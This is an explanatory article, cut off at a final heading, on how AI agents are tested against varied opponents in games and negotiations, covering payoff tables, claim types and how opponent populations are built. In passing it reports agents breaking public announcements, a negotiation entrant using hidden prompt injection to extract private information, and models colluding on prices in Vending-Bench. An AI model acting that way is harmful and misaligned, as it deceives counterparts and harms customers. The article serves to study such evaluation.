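# What testing an AI system against varied opponents shows about its conduct with unknown counterparts

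## What a test against other agents measures and which claims are drawn from it

Testing an AI system against other agents means letting it play, bargain or work with them under set rules and recording what happens. For example, two language models might haggle over a second-hand bicycle, or five might decide each round how many fish to take from a shared lake. The system under test is the focal agent. Any other agent it deals with, human or AI, is a counterpart, and a counterpart in a test is an opponent, even if the game rewards cooperation. Testers collect scores from many encounters and often use them to predict how the focal agent will behave with counterparts it has not been tested against.

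That last step has started to matter outside research. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe agents that have begun to deal with each other across company boundaries, some of them with unknown parties on the open internet. The firms they consulted still rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. But a company that sends an agent out cannot inspect the agents it will meet or bring them into its own sandbox. Where no joint testing exists, it can only build plausible counterparts itself, and these may differ from the real ones. AI developers are unsure too. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is reportedly asking law firms how lawyers negotiate for a client and still honour a fair outcome, and considering how its agents should judge the reliability of other AI systems without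 becoming increasingly suspicious (NDTV Profit, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, relaying the Financial Times).

### How a counterpart differs from a test question

Unlike a multiplication problem, which stays the same whoever attempts it, a counterpart has its own aims, and its next move may depend on what the focal agent has just done. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a suite of test games around the fact that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment. Their example is a maker of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and rival fleets. A policy that works well against one fixed set of co-players can become useless when the co-players change.

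In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for a user, the simulated counterparty opens with an offer and has a cap, the most it will currently concede. After each rejection or counter-proposal, it gives up a fixed fraction of the gap between its offer and the cap. The cap rises when the focal agent produces evidence that counts under the counterparty's policy, such as a receipt within the return window. It rises again if the agent escalates the dispute and an escalation route is available. Two focal agents can therefore get quite different offers from the same counterparty. Because the counterparty follows a deterministic rule, testers can also replay an episode with and without one sentence that gives away private information. If the focal agent also follows fixed rules, the difference between the two results is exactly the loss caused by that sentence.

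Prices in real trades also depend on the counterpart. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees. Some parallel runs randomly assigned people to a stronger model, Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 a deal with Haiku buyers and $18.63 with Opus buyers, but these averages don't control for which items were sold. A better comparison uses the 161 items that sold in at least two runs. For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Every agent came from one company, so the experiment doesn't show how much an unfamiliar agent from elsewhere would change the price.

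### Games, policies and the prisoner's dilemma

The terms used to describe these tests come from game theory. A game specifies what each player can do, what each player sees, and how the moves determine payoffs, the numbers that measure how well each player did. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Haggling is mixed-motive because both sides usually prefer some deal to none but disagree about the price.

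A policy specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every history the agent may have seen. A language model fits this definition because it gives probabilities for what to write next after any conversation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) also counts the code around the model as part of the policy. By that definition, a developer who rewrites the memory module has, strictly speaking, a new focal agent to test.

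The prisoner's dilemma is the standard mixed-motive example. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player scores more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), but if both defect, each gets less than if both had cooperated. In the repeated version, the same two players play many rounds and see each other's past moves, so defecting now can lower a player's score in later rounds.

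A first example can use ten rounds and three simple policies: always cooperate, always defect, and tit for tat, which cooperates in round one and then copies the counterpart's previous move. The table gives the focal agent's total points over the ten rounds.

| Focal policy | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
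| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

### A very large table, mostly blank

V(p, q, r) is the result when focal policy p meets counterpart q under rules r. If r is the ten-round game above, V(tit for tat, always defect, r) is 9, because tit for tat scores nothing in the first round and one point in each of the other nine. If chance plays a role, V is the expected result, and a single run gives a noisy estimate of it. With more than two players, q is the whole group of counterparts. Smith and colleagues use a closely related notation for the score of a focal strategy in a scenario, which specifies the rules, the background strategy, and whether the focal strategy is in the majority or the minority.

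The full table has a row for every focal policy, a column for every counterpart, and another sheet for every set of rules. It is very large even for the ten-round toy game. Before round one, a counterpart has seen nothing. Before round two, it has seen one of two possible moves from the focal agent, and before round ten, one of 512 possible records. That makes 1,023 situations, and a counterpart can either cooperate or defect in each, so there are 2^1023 different counterparts, a 308-digit number, even without including those that choose at random. If the players can also send each other messages in English, there are too many possible counterparts to usefully count.

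Actual tests fill in a few of these cells, sometimes very carefully. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, crosses three regimes (variants of the setting) with six families of counterpart behaviour. It runs each agent through 100 episodes for each of the 18 pairs, or 1,800 in total, balanced between buyer and seller roles and by which side opens. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) puts rule-based, search-based, optimising, learned and language-model negotiators into one market, then varies how many rivals are present and how scarce the other side is. Both designs leave nearly all of the table blank, and claims about unknown counterparts concern those blank cells.

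### Three claims and what would refute them

An average-case claim concerns expected results over a stated distribution D of counterparts and rules:

> E[V(p, q, r)] ≥ c, with (q, r) drawn from D.

Tit for tat averages 23 points when the three counterparts in the small table turn up equally often. If four in five counterparts always defect and the other two types split the remainder evenly, it averages 13.2. Only the distribution D differs between the two cases, so an average-case claim conveys very little unless it specifies D. Refuting such a claim requires enough cases drawn from D to show that the average lies below c by more than chance would explain, so one ruinous counterpart is not enough. The same applies to claims about a failure rate, where V is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise and the claim sets an upper limit on the average.

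A worst-case claim covers every counterpart in a stated class Q and every set of rules in a stated class R:

> For every q in Q and every r in R, V(p, q, r) ≥ c.

A single counterexample refutes a claim about every possible counterpart. Proving such a claim by testing would normally mean trying every counterpart, which is feasible for tit for tat. Because tit for tat never randomises, the 2^1023 deterministic counterparts in a ten-move game can produce only 1,024 different sequences of moves against it. Its lowest total across those sequences is 9. Counterparts that randomise only mix these sequences, so tit for tat's expected score is at least 9 against every possible counterpart in this game. The same method can't be used for a language model, because nobody can enumerate the conversations it might have. For two-player zero-sum games, a standard worst-case measure is exploitability, which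 is how much a best response gains against a policy beyond the value of the game.

The third claim is that at least one failure exists:

> There is a q in Q and an r in R with V(p, q, r) < c.

This claim is the negation of the worst-case claim, so whatever establishes one refutes the other. A single well-documented case proves it, provided the testers repeat the encounter often enough to distinguish a low expected result from one unlucky run. A search that finds no such case does not refute it, however long the search took. Reid and colleagues likewise note that, for counterparts that hide what they can do, one example shows that a capability exists, while showing its absence would take exhaustive testing against an adversary trying to avoid the test.

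A worst-case claim over Q implies the matching average-case claim for any distribution over Q, but an average-case claim does not imply the worst-case one. People often overlook this and go from "it did well against our opponents" to "it is safe with other agents". *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly a model's conduct in one game can predict its conduct in another. The study put groups of five language-model agents through six games in which each agent privately plans a move, publicly announces one and then acts. In Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, five copies of Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of their announcements in 1,000 agent-rounds. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player must give up some reward or all lose, the same model broke 61.9% of its announcements.

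The opposite mistake is to use one discovered failure to predict how often the system will fail. Finding a failure shows only that it can happen. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 deals would be hard to notice in a trial of 1,800 episodes, but would happen about a hundred times in a million deals.

The claim a developer needs depends a good deal on whether counterparts choose their targets. If they turn up regardless of the focal agent's weaknesses, as most shoppers would, an average over a realistic D is the natural choice. That average is reliable only if the simulated opponents resemble real ones and the focal agent doesn't act differently because it recognises a test. If counterparts can pick their targets, D is no longer fixed. A trick that one counterpart in 10,000 knows on the first day may be common knowledge a month later, and the old average would no longer describe the current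 population. For agents in open environments, Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be adversarial, however cooperative it first appears. Following that advice in effect requires worst-case evidence, which is the hardest kind to get.

### Payoff and conduct

A test against other agents can record the focal agent's payoff, such as points, dollars or deals won, and its conduct, meaning whether it deceived, threatened or broke agreements. The two need separate tables. The rules must also allow such conduct for a test to measure it. Players in the basic prisoner's dilemma cannot talk, so defecting breaks no promise, and a clean record in that game is no evidence that an agent is honest.

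Shi and colleagues measured both payoffs and how often agents broke their announcements, and found that groups with similar rates of broken announcements could earn very different payoffs. In their Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. If all order cheap, each gets 3.00. If all order expensive, each gets 2.00, and no one can do better by switching alone. Groups of Llama-4-Maverick agents broke their announcements 98.4% of the time and averaged 2.99, while groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs 96.7% of the time and got 2.00. The Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which benefited everyone, whereas the GPT agents ordered expensive meals every round. So we can't tell from payoffs how often agents break their word, or from the number of broken announcements whether anyone was worse off.

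In other settings, changes in conduct hardly affect the payoff. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports on a second Anthropic experiment, in which agents traded books for 201 employees. Half the agents were told to be ruthless. The other half were also told to make sure everyone went home with a book, and they accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless agents. Being ruthless added 0.02 points to the experiment's score, while having Opus instead of Haiku added 0.12. A reader with only the scores could therefore tell which model an agent ran on more easily than how it treated people.

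High payoffs can also come from bad conduct. In a competition at MIT with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, one of the most effective entrants used prompt injection, according to Clubic. It hid instructions in its messages that pushed the other agent to reveal private information. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* reports that warm, friendly agents tended to get better outcomes, but it also lists prompt injection among the tactics that can be highly effective. Some scoring rules encourage bad conduct. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), a client agent picks the winner of a bidding contest from the transcript alone, and one of its criteria is whether the bidder explicitly promised to meet the requirements, so a bidder that cannot deliver loses nothing by promising to.

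Vending-Bench, a simulation in which models run vending-machine businesses for a year, scores them on their final bank balance, so its ranking can mislead readers about how the models behave. In a July 2026 round with three competing models, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, as TechFeed reports. It had also proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), from Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, describes a model that earned less than its predecessors, and so scored lower, but behaved better, with fewer price cartels and none of the deception that the company had found in earlier models.

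Price cartels are another harm that the focal agents' returns don't reveal, because every seller in a cartel can do well. Leibo and colleagues suggest also measuring how the other players' returns change when the focal agents arrive. Even that would miss the damage from a price cartel unless the testers also measure how customers fare.

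## How opponent populations are built and how much they cover

Whether testers record payoffs or conduct, their results depend on the opponents they used. Testers can write a strategy by hand, train an agent by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward), fit a model to recordings of human play, give a language model a character to act out, or invite outsiders to submit agents. Each method tends to leave out a different sort of behaviour, so the choice of method limits which failures a test can find.

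### Five ways to make an opponent

A hand-written opponent, such as tit for tat, is a short program based on its author's idea of how a counterpart might act. Such programs take little compute to run, and other testers can repeat the test exactly, but they leave out whatever their author didn't think of. They also become harder to write as games get more complex. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar teammates, describes rule-based partners as laborious to build and hard to extend to new games. An opponent that moves at random avoids this work, but it has no skill, so it can't stand in for a competent stranger.

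With reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a game and a reward, and training produces a policy that earns a lot of that reward. Often the reward is the game's own score and the agent practises against copies of itself (self-play). Researchers then repeat the training from different random starting points and treat the resulting agents as different opponents. Wang and colleagues compared two pools made this way and found them similar. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) compares earlier training methods in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. As a result of this similarity, agents from most of those methods did much worse with partners trained by another method than with partners trained by their own. So a held-out opponent, one the focal agent has never met, can still be close to a copy of the agents that the focal agent trained with.

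Changing the reward gives more variety. A designer can reward one agent for fetching plates and another for getting in the way, and each agent learns how to do this through training. This still misses behaviour that nobody thought to reward. It probably also misses muddled counterparts, since training pushes each agent to pursue a single aim competently. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes an attempt to add some human clumsiness by using figures from physiology to limit what partners can perceive and how they can move. These partners behaved broadly like real players but varied less.

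A model fitted to human play learns from recordings to predict what the recorded player did next. This imitator can then play as many games as the tester likes, but good recordings are scarce and expensive. The imitator also has little to copy in situations that the recorded players never reached, and it can easily miss habits that only a few of them had. Wang and colleagues conclude that the imitators commonly used in Overcooked don't represent the diversity of human players.

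A language model can haggle or make promises without further training if it is given a persona, a written description of the character it should play. However, its characters tend to be stereotypes.

To get opponents from outsiders, testers need to publish rules and a scoring formula. The agents they receive are built on ideas the testers never had. Leibo and colleagues trace this approach to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who organised contests between strategies submitted by different researchers. But entrants usually want to win, so a contest is a poor way to find counterparts that would accept a loss to ruin somebody else, or that are just badly built.

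### How Melting Pot builds a test

Melting Pot, the suite of test games from Leibo and colleagues, relies mainly on opponents with altered rewards. Each game is built on a substrate, an environment made up of the map, the objects and the rules of physics, without players. In the substrate Clean Up, for example, players earn reward for harvesting berries, but the berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and cleaning the river earns nothing.

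Developers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like. Separately, the designers prepare a background population, the set of opponents for the test. They pick a behaviour, then choose a reward that should produce it. If no single reward works, they train several simple behaviours and connect them with a few lines of code. They used this method to make an opponent for Clean Up that cleans only while other players are cleaning. Each candidate opponent then plays 10 to 30 episodes with other trained agents, and the designers discard any that don't behave as intended.

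A substrate together with a background population makes a scenario. Focal agents never train in a scenario and can't retrain during the test. If m of the seats belong to focal agents, the score is

> S = (1/m) × (the sum of the expected rewards of the m focal players),

with the focal policies drawn from the developer's population and the others from the background population. The designers leave the background players' rewards out of this average. Since the score is an expectation over one particular background population, it supports an average-case claim about that population.

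The number of focal seats changes what the scenario tests. In resident mode the focal agents are the majority, for example six of the players in an eight-player game. This tests whether the cooperation they developed among themselves survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode the focal agents are the minority and have to learn the other players' conventions. Melting Pot also has a universalization mode, in which copies of a single focal policy fill every seat.

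These tests revealed problems that were not visible in training scores. Leibo and colleagues trained some "prosocial" agents, which shared their rewards with one another during training. In Stag Hunt, where cooperation pays off only if others cooperate too, some of them scored as well as the selfish versions in training but closer to random play in the test scenarios. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In one of the chemistry games, a group of agents did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in universalization mode, because some members had learned jobs that depended on others doing the rest.

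The first version of Melting Pot had about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 250, built on over 50 substrates, and adds games in which players have different roles and so see and do different things. But a behaviour gets into a scenario only if a designer thought of it, managed to train agents to do it and kept it after the quality check. The original suite also left out games built around language, so it couldn't include an opponent that lies in a negotiation. Because the suite is public, its opponents remain held-out only as long as developers choose not to train on them.

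### Why no test can include every opponent

More designers and more computers would not fix this. Even in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a deterministic opponent's plan must specify a move for each of the 1,023 possible histories of the other side's moves, which gives the 2^1023 plans counted earlier, or about 9 × 10^307. A computer that had tried a billion plans a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26 of them.

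The number of plans is manageable only in very short games. Two rounds allow 8 plans, three allow 128, and five allow about 2.1 billion. Going from ten rounds to eleven raises the total from 2^1023 to 2^2047. If each player has three actions instead of two, ten rounds produce 29,524 histories, and the number of plans has 14,087 digits.

A match also shows very little of the opponent's plan. Ten rounds pass through ten histories, so the tester sees 10 of the opponent's 1,023 choices, and 2^1013 different plans would have produced the same match. This helps a bit, because one match stands for all of those plans, but which plans it stands for depends on the focal agent's moves. If a developer edits the prompt and the focal agent now defects in round four, where it used to cooperate, play from round five on passes through histories that the earlier match never reached. Opponents that looked identical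 before may now act differently, so the old match no longer covers them.

Nearly all of these plans are nonsense. A plan picked at random from the full set amounts to a coin flip after every history, and few people would deploy such an agent. Once testers exclude such plans, their coverage refers to a smaller class of opponents that they chose themselves. Wang and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that the partners an agent will meet in use can be described by rewards for particular events, such as picking up an onion, and they build their test partners accordingly. If real partners don't fit that description, covering the class thoroughly won't help much.

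### Opponents that look different but test the same thing

After choosing a class of opponents, testers still need to know whether the ones they took from it are varied. The easy way is to compare the opponents' outputs. *MINDGAMES* (2026), an arena for language-model agents submitted by outside teams, converts each agent's responses into lists of numbers that represent the text, averages them and measures how close the averages are. Agents were more alike by this measure in Codenames and Colonel Blotto, where responses follow a strict format, than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma or the party game Secret Mafia, so some of the measured similarity comes from the answer format.

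In *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, Jing, Li and colleagues look at play instead of wording. They separate variety in strength from variety in style, and train opponents to be identifiable from a record of their play. They aim to produce better training partners, but the same idea could help someone choose opponents for a test.

Even so, opponents that are easy to tell apart can all pose the same problem. In the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible opponents that follow a fixed schedule whatever the focal agent does, and no two play the same sequence. The best response to all of them is to defect in every round, because nothing the focal agent does can change the opponent's later moves. The best response to tit for tat, however, is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. A focal agent that always defects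 would get the highest possible score against each of the 1,024 schedules but only 14 points against tit for tat.

ZSC-Eval is built to avoid this kind of duplication. ("ZSC" stands for zero-shot coordination, meaning cooperation with partners an agent has never practised with.) It first generates candidate partners by training each one on an altered reward,

> r_w = r + w · φ,

where r is the game's own reward, φ records which events have just happened and w says how much this partner gains or loses from each of them. Caps on the size and number of the weights rule out very odd preferences. A second agent trains alongside each candidate but receives only r, so it learns an approximate best response to that candidate. Wang and colleagues keep r in the candidate's reward to stop it from sabotaging the kitchen. This suits a study of teamwork, but it also means that the test includes no partner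 whose aim is to make the team fail.

The toolkit then chooses a subset of the candidates. For each best response i, it counts how often each kind of event occurs and puts the average counts in a list θ_i. It then builds a table K with entries K_ij = θ_i · θ_j and searches for the subset whose table has the largest determinant. Wang and colleagues call this determinant best-response diversity, or BR-Div. With two partners, the determinant equals the squared area of the parallelogram that the two lists span, so it is zero if the lists point in the same direction.

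In an invented example, partners A and B move around the kitchen in very different ways, but the best response to either is to fetch 1 onion and deliver 4 plates. The best response to partner C is to fetch 4 onions and deliver 1 plate. The determinant for A and B is 17 × 17 − 17² = 0. For A and C it is 17 × 17 − 8² = 225, so the toolkit would pair A with C. When Wang and colleagues instead selected partners for differences in the partners' own behaviour, the best responses were less varied.

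To score a focal agent, the toolkit uses what Wang and colleagues call best-response proximity, or BR-Prox:

> BR-Prox = (the focal agent's return with a partner) / (the best response's return with that partner).

Suppose a focal agent earns 40 with a weak partner and 90 with a strong one, while the best response to each partner would earn 50 and 180. The agent's raw return is higher with the strong partner, but its ratio to the best response is lower, at 0.5 compared with 0.8 for the weak partner. The actual tests showed a similar pattern, with existing training methods further from the best response when paired with expert partners than with moderate ones.

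Wang and colleagues also asked people to play with agents from five training methods and checked which artificial partners ranked the methods in the same order. They report the following rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, for two kitchen layouts:

| Partners used in the test | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitators of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
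| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This favours ZSC-Eval, but with only five methods to rank, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. Careful selection also may not always be needed. When *CooT* (2025) replaced its selected partners with randomly sampled ones, the comparison between its method and the three best rivals stayed much the same. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) still uses the selection step, picking 12 test partners from 24 candidates in one game and from 60 in another.

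The way ZSC-Eval combines the ratios is a bigger problem for somebody worried about unknown counterparts. It discards the top and bottom quarters and averages the middle half. This makes the average steadier, but the headline score can leave out a partner with whom the focal agent fails completely. Wang and colleagues also recommend reporting the spread. *PopGen* (2026) suggests that the worst results deserve a separate look. When agents were trained with larger and more varied sets of partners, their reward with the worst held-out partner rose, while the gains in average reward levelled off beyond four training partners. In some games, agents trained by self-play earned no reward with their worst partner.

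Best responses are also the wrong guide to choosing partners for some purposes. They depend on payoff, so two partners can have the same best response even if only one of them tempts the focal agent to lie, and a test of honesty needs both partners. The ZSC-Eval partners also keep one policy throughout, whereas *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) swaps the partner's policy in the middle of an episode. One version of its agent was so confident in its estimate of the first partner's strategy that it failed to adjust to the new one.

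### Many personas, one language model

Language models have made it easy to add opponents, since each new one needs only a paragraph of description. *PersonaFactory* (2026) offers 743,010 personas from 177 countries, but as a group they are younger, better educated and more comfortable with technology than the general population, and many are students or work in tech.

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) found that simply asking a model for diverse personas produces clusters of stereotypes. They distinguish two goals for a population. Density matching means including each type of person about as often as in real life, which is necessary for claims about the average case. Support coverage means including every type at least once, however rare, which is more useful for finding failures. To improve coverage, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the program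 that generates the personas, and kept the versions whose personas gave the most varied answers to questionnaires. On new questionnaires, the best program reached a coverage score of 0.82, compared with 0.65 for a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had revised for diversity without the repeated search, and 0.49 for a standard generator.

But these personas were answering questions, and varied answers don't guarantee varied play. Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025), in *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, gave 50 personas to language models and had them set priorities for a game of conquest similar to Risk. A program then chose moves at random, weighted by those priorities. When the models set the priorities directly, the persona made little difference. Clear differences appeared only when the models first filled in a personality questionnaire in character and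 the researchers converted the answers into priorities. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports something similar for groups working on a shared task. It mattered whether the agents had personas, but not which ones, and groups with more varied personas did no better or worse. A tester who wants both a cautious and a reckless opponent should therefore check that their moves differ.

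If all the personas run on one model, they may also share its blind spots, so a trick the model would never come up with is likely to be missing from all of them. Researchers still disagree about how alike language models are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2025 claim that different models converge on the same few ideas, whose best-known example was that metaphors about time fall into two groups. In their sample of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, but there was a long tail of rarer comparisons. They point out that the original work had no human responses to compare with, and show that different prompts increase the measured variety. This suggests that a model may be capable of unusual behaviour that test designers will rarely see if they use default prompts.

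*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison. People and 16 language models were asked to name something, such as a city or a letter of the alphabet, and were sometimes rewarded for giving a different answer from their partner's. Even with that reward, pairs of humans matched 3.5% of the time and two copies of the same model matched 27% of the time, about the rate expected if both picked at random from fewer than four answers. The tendency to match was weaker between different models. Giving the models personas or making their output more random also reduced matching, but neither closed the gap with humans. These were one-word answers, so we can't infer from them how alike the models would be in a long negotiation.

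The same experiment suggests that tests can overstate how well the focal agent cooperates. When the reward was for giving the same answer, copies of one model succeeded 72% of the time and humans 31%. If a developer tests an agent with opponents that run on the agent's own model, some of its apparent skill at cooperation may come from copies of a model tending to choose the same answer. The agent would benefit less from this with a counterpart built on another model.

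Translating the prompts may add more variety to an opponent population than adding another model. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) sorted the play of several models, including the now dated GPT-4o, into standard strategies for repeated games. The language of the prompt affected the mix of strategies more than the choice of model did. Prompts in Arabic produced the largest share of play that always defects, while prompts in English and Chinese favoured repeating a move that had just worked and switching after one that hadn't.

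## What changing the rules of the game adds

Translating a prompt changes the wording of the test but leaves the opponent's strategy and the payoffs the same. Wording is one of the test conditions that r stands for in V(p, q, r), along with the payoffs, the number of rounds, the number of players, the chance of mistakes and the available moves. Testers can hold the opponents fixed and change any one of these conditions, and how to read the result depends on which one they changed. If an agent defects more when the payoff for defecting rises, it may simply be playing well. If it defects more because the prompt mentions business instead of friends, and the payoffs are the same, then the original result came partly from the wording and can't be credited to the structure of the game alone.

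### Payoffs

Multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by ten doesn't change the incentives, so an agent that maximizes expected points should play as before. Raising only the reward for defecting against a cooperator gives the agent more reason to defect. Changing the ranking of the payoffs makes a different game. If mutual cooperation pays 10 and defecting against a cooperator pays 5, the game is a Stag Hunt, and an agent that keeps defecting against a cooperative partner is probably ignoring the payoffs.

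*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested whether models cooperate more with a counterpart that the prompt describes as similar to them. Cooperation rates held steady when each player received an extra 3 or 7 points whenever the other cooperated. This is the desired result in a single round, because a player's own move doesn't affect whether it gets the bonus. Scaling the payoffs, however, may affect cooperation. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* varied only the size of the payoffs in a ten-round game with neutral labels for the two moves, and the title of *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) states that there is an effect. If scaling alone changes play, a result for stakes of 5 points may not hold for stakes of 5,000.

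### The number of rounds and the chance of ending

When both players know which round is the last, defecting in that round costs nothing later. An uncertain ending removes this safe moment. Suppose the game ends after each round with probability e, so that it lasts 1/e rounds on average. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected totals against tit for tat are:

> always cooperate: 3/e
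>
> always defect: 5 + (1 − e)/e = 4 + 1/e

Cooperating earns more than defecting when e is below one half. At a 10% chance of ending, cooperating earns a total of 30 and defecting earns 14. At 25% the totals are 12 and 8, and at 75% they are 4 and about 5.3. So an agent that cooperates at 10% and defects at 75% is consistently choosing the option that earns more, even though its behaviour looks very different.

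*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used seven tournaments modelled on Axelrod's to test whether language models make this switch. Six started with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every player played every other, which took 276 matches, and the strategies that scored better got more copies in the next phase. The seventh tournament had three language models, a random player and a program that infers its opponent's strategy. The prompts gave the models the payoffs, the chance of the match ending and the moves so far. The models made almost 32,000 decisions and wrote a short reason for each. The table shows how often they cooperated.

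| Tournament | Gemini | OpenAI | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Older models, 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Newer models, 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Newer models, 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Newer models, 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
| Newer models, 10%, random player put back each phase | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Three language models together, 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

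The newer Gemini model, 2.5 Flash, roughly followed the arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini did the opposite and had disappeared from the 75% tournament by the third phase. Claude 3 Haiku played in only one tournament, so its response to the chance of ending is unknown. In that tournament, it cooperated again after 62.6% of the rounds in which an opponent had exploited it, compared with 47.3% for the OpenAI model and 9.1% for Gemini.

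Payne and Alloui-Cros think the OpenAI model became more cooperative when matches were likely to end sooner, but part of the rise to 95.7% may come from the shorter matches themselves. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, most matches stop after one round. The cooperation rate then consists largely of opening moves, and a model that opens by cooperating has little time to retaliate. This can't explain Gemini's collapse, because fewer chances to retaliate should have raised its rate. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed from phase to phase. The models are also old by now, so the percentages matter less than the fact that the same rule change moved two models in opposite directions.

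Some apparent responses to a game's length are responses to how the length is worded. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) put six models through an experiment that other researchers had run with people. Some sessions announced one, two or four rounds. Others announced a 0, 50 or 75% chance of continuing after each round, which gives the same average lengths. "One round" and "continues with probability 0" describe the same game, and people cooperated at similar rates under both, 10.3% and 9.2%. The models cooperated 16.2% of the time under the first description and 33.3% under the second. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 37.5% to 100%, though each of those figures rests on only 32 choices.

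The same experiment also changed the incentives by raising the chance of another round from 50% to 75%. With payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if that chance exceeds 35/65, or about 54%. People's cooperation rose from 27.4% to 37.6%, while the models' average fell slightly, from 38.4% to 37.8%. On average, then, the models responded to being told that the game might continue but did not respond to how likely that was.

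### More players, mistakes and extra moves

Cooperation gets riskier with more players, even if the agent trusts each of them as much as before. In Weakest Link, for example, one slacker hurts everyone. If each of the other players does its part with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, the chance that they all do is 90% with one other player, 66% with four, and 39% with nine. An agent that makes an effort in a pair but holds back in a group of ten may therefore be cautious rather than hostile. Retaliation is also harder to target in a group, because defecting to punish one player usually hurts the others too.

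In game theory, noise means that players sometimes make a move they didn't intend or misread the other player's move. Two copies of tit for tat would normally earn 30 points each over ten rounds. If one defects by accident in round three, the other copies the defection in round four, the first copies it back in round five, and they keep taking turns exploiting each other, so each ends up with 26. A second accident can restore cooperation or leave both defecting for the rest of the match. Generous tit for tat, one of the classic strategies in the tournaments above, forgives a defection 10% of the time to break such cycles. More forgiveness is therefore a sensible response to noise, but an agent that forgives as readily when accidents can't happen is easier to exploit.

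Payne and Alloui-Cros kept reintroducing a random player, which they treated as a source of noise. With that player present, GPT-4o mini cooperated 23.4% of the time after an opponent had exploited it, up from 15.5%, and Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, up from 3.4%. But a random player is another opponent, and forgiving it gains nothing because its next move doesn't depend on earlier moves. To test the response to noise itself, the tester would keep the same opponents and switch some of their moves at random.

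A tester can add messages, which give agents a chance to lie, or add a useless move. In a single round, a third option with a lower payoff than defecting, whatever the counterpart does, gives a payoff-maximising player no reason to change its choice. If cooperation shifts anyway, the agent is responding to which options are available. The result is harder to interpret over many rounds, because a player could use the low-payoff move as a punishment. Testers also can't list every move when agents describe their actions in ordinary language, as in the Concordia environments.

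### The same game in different words

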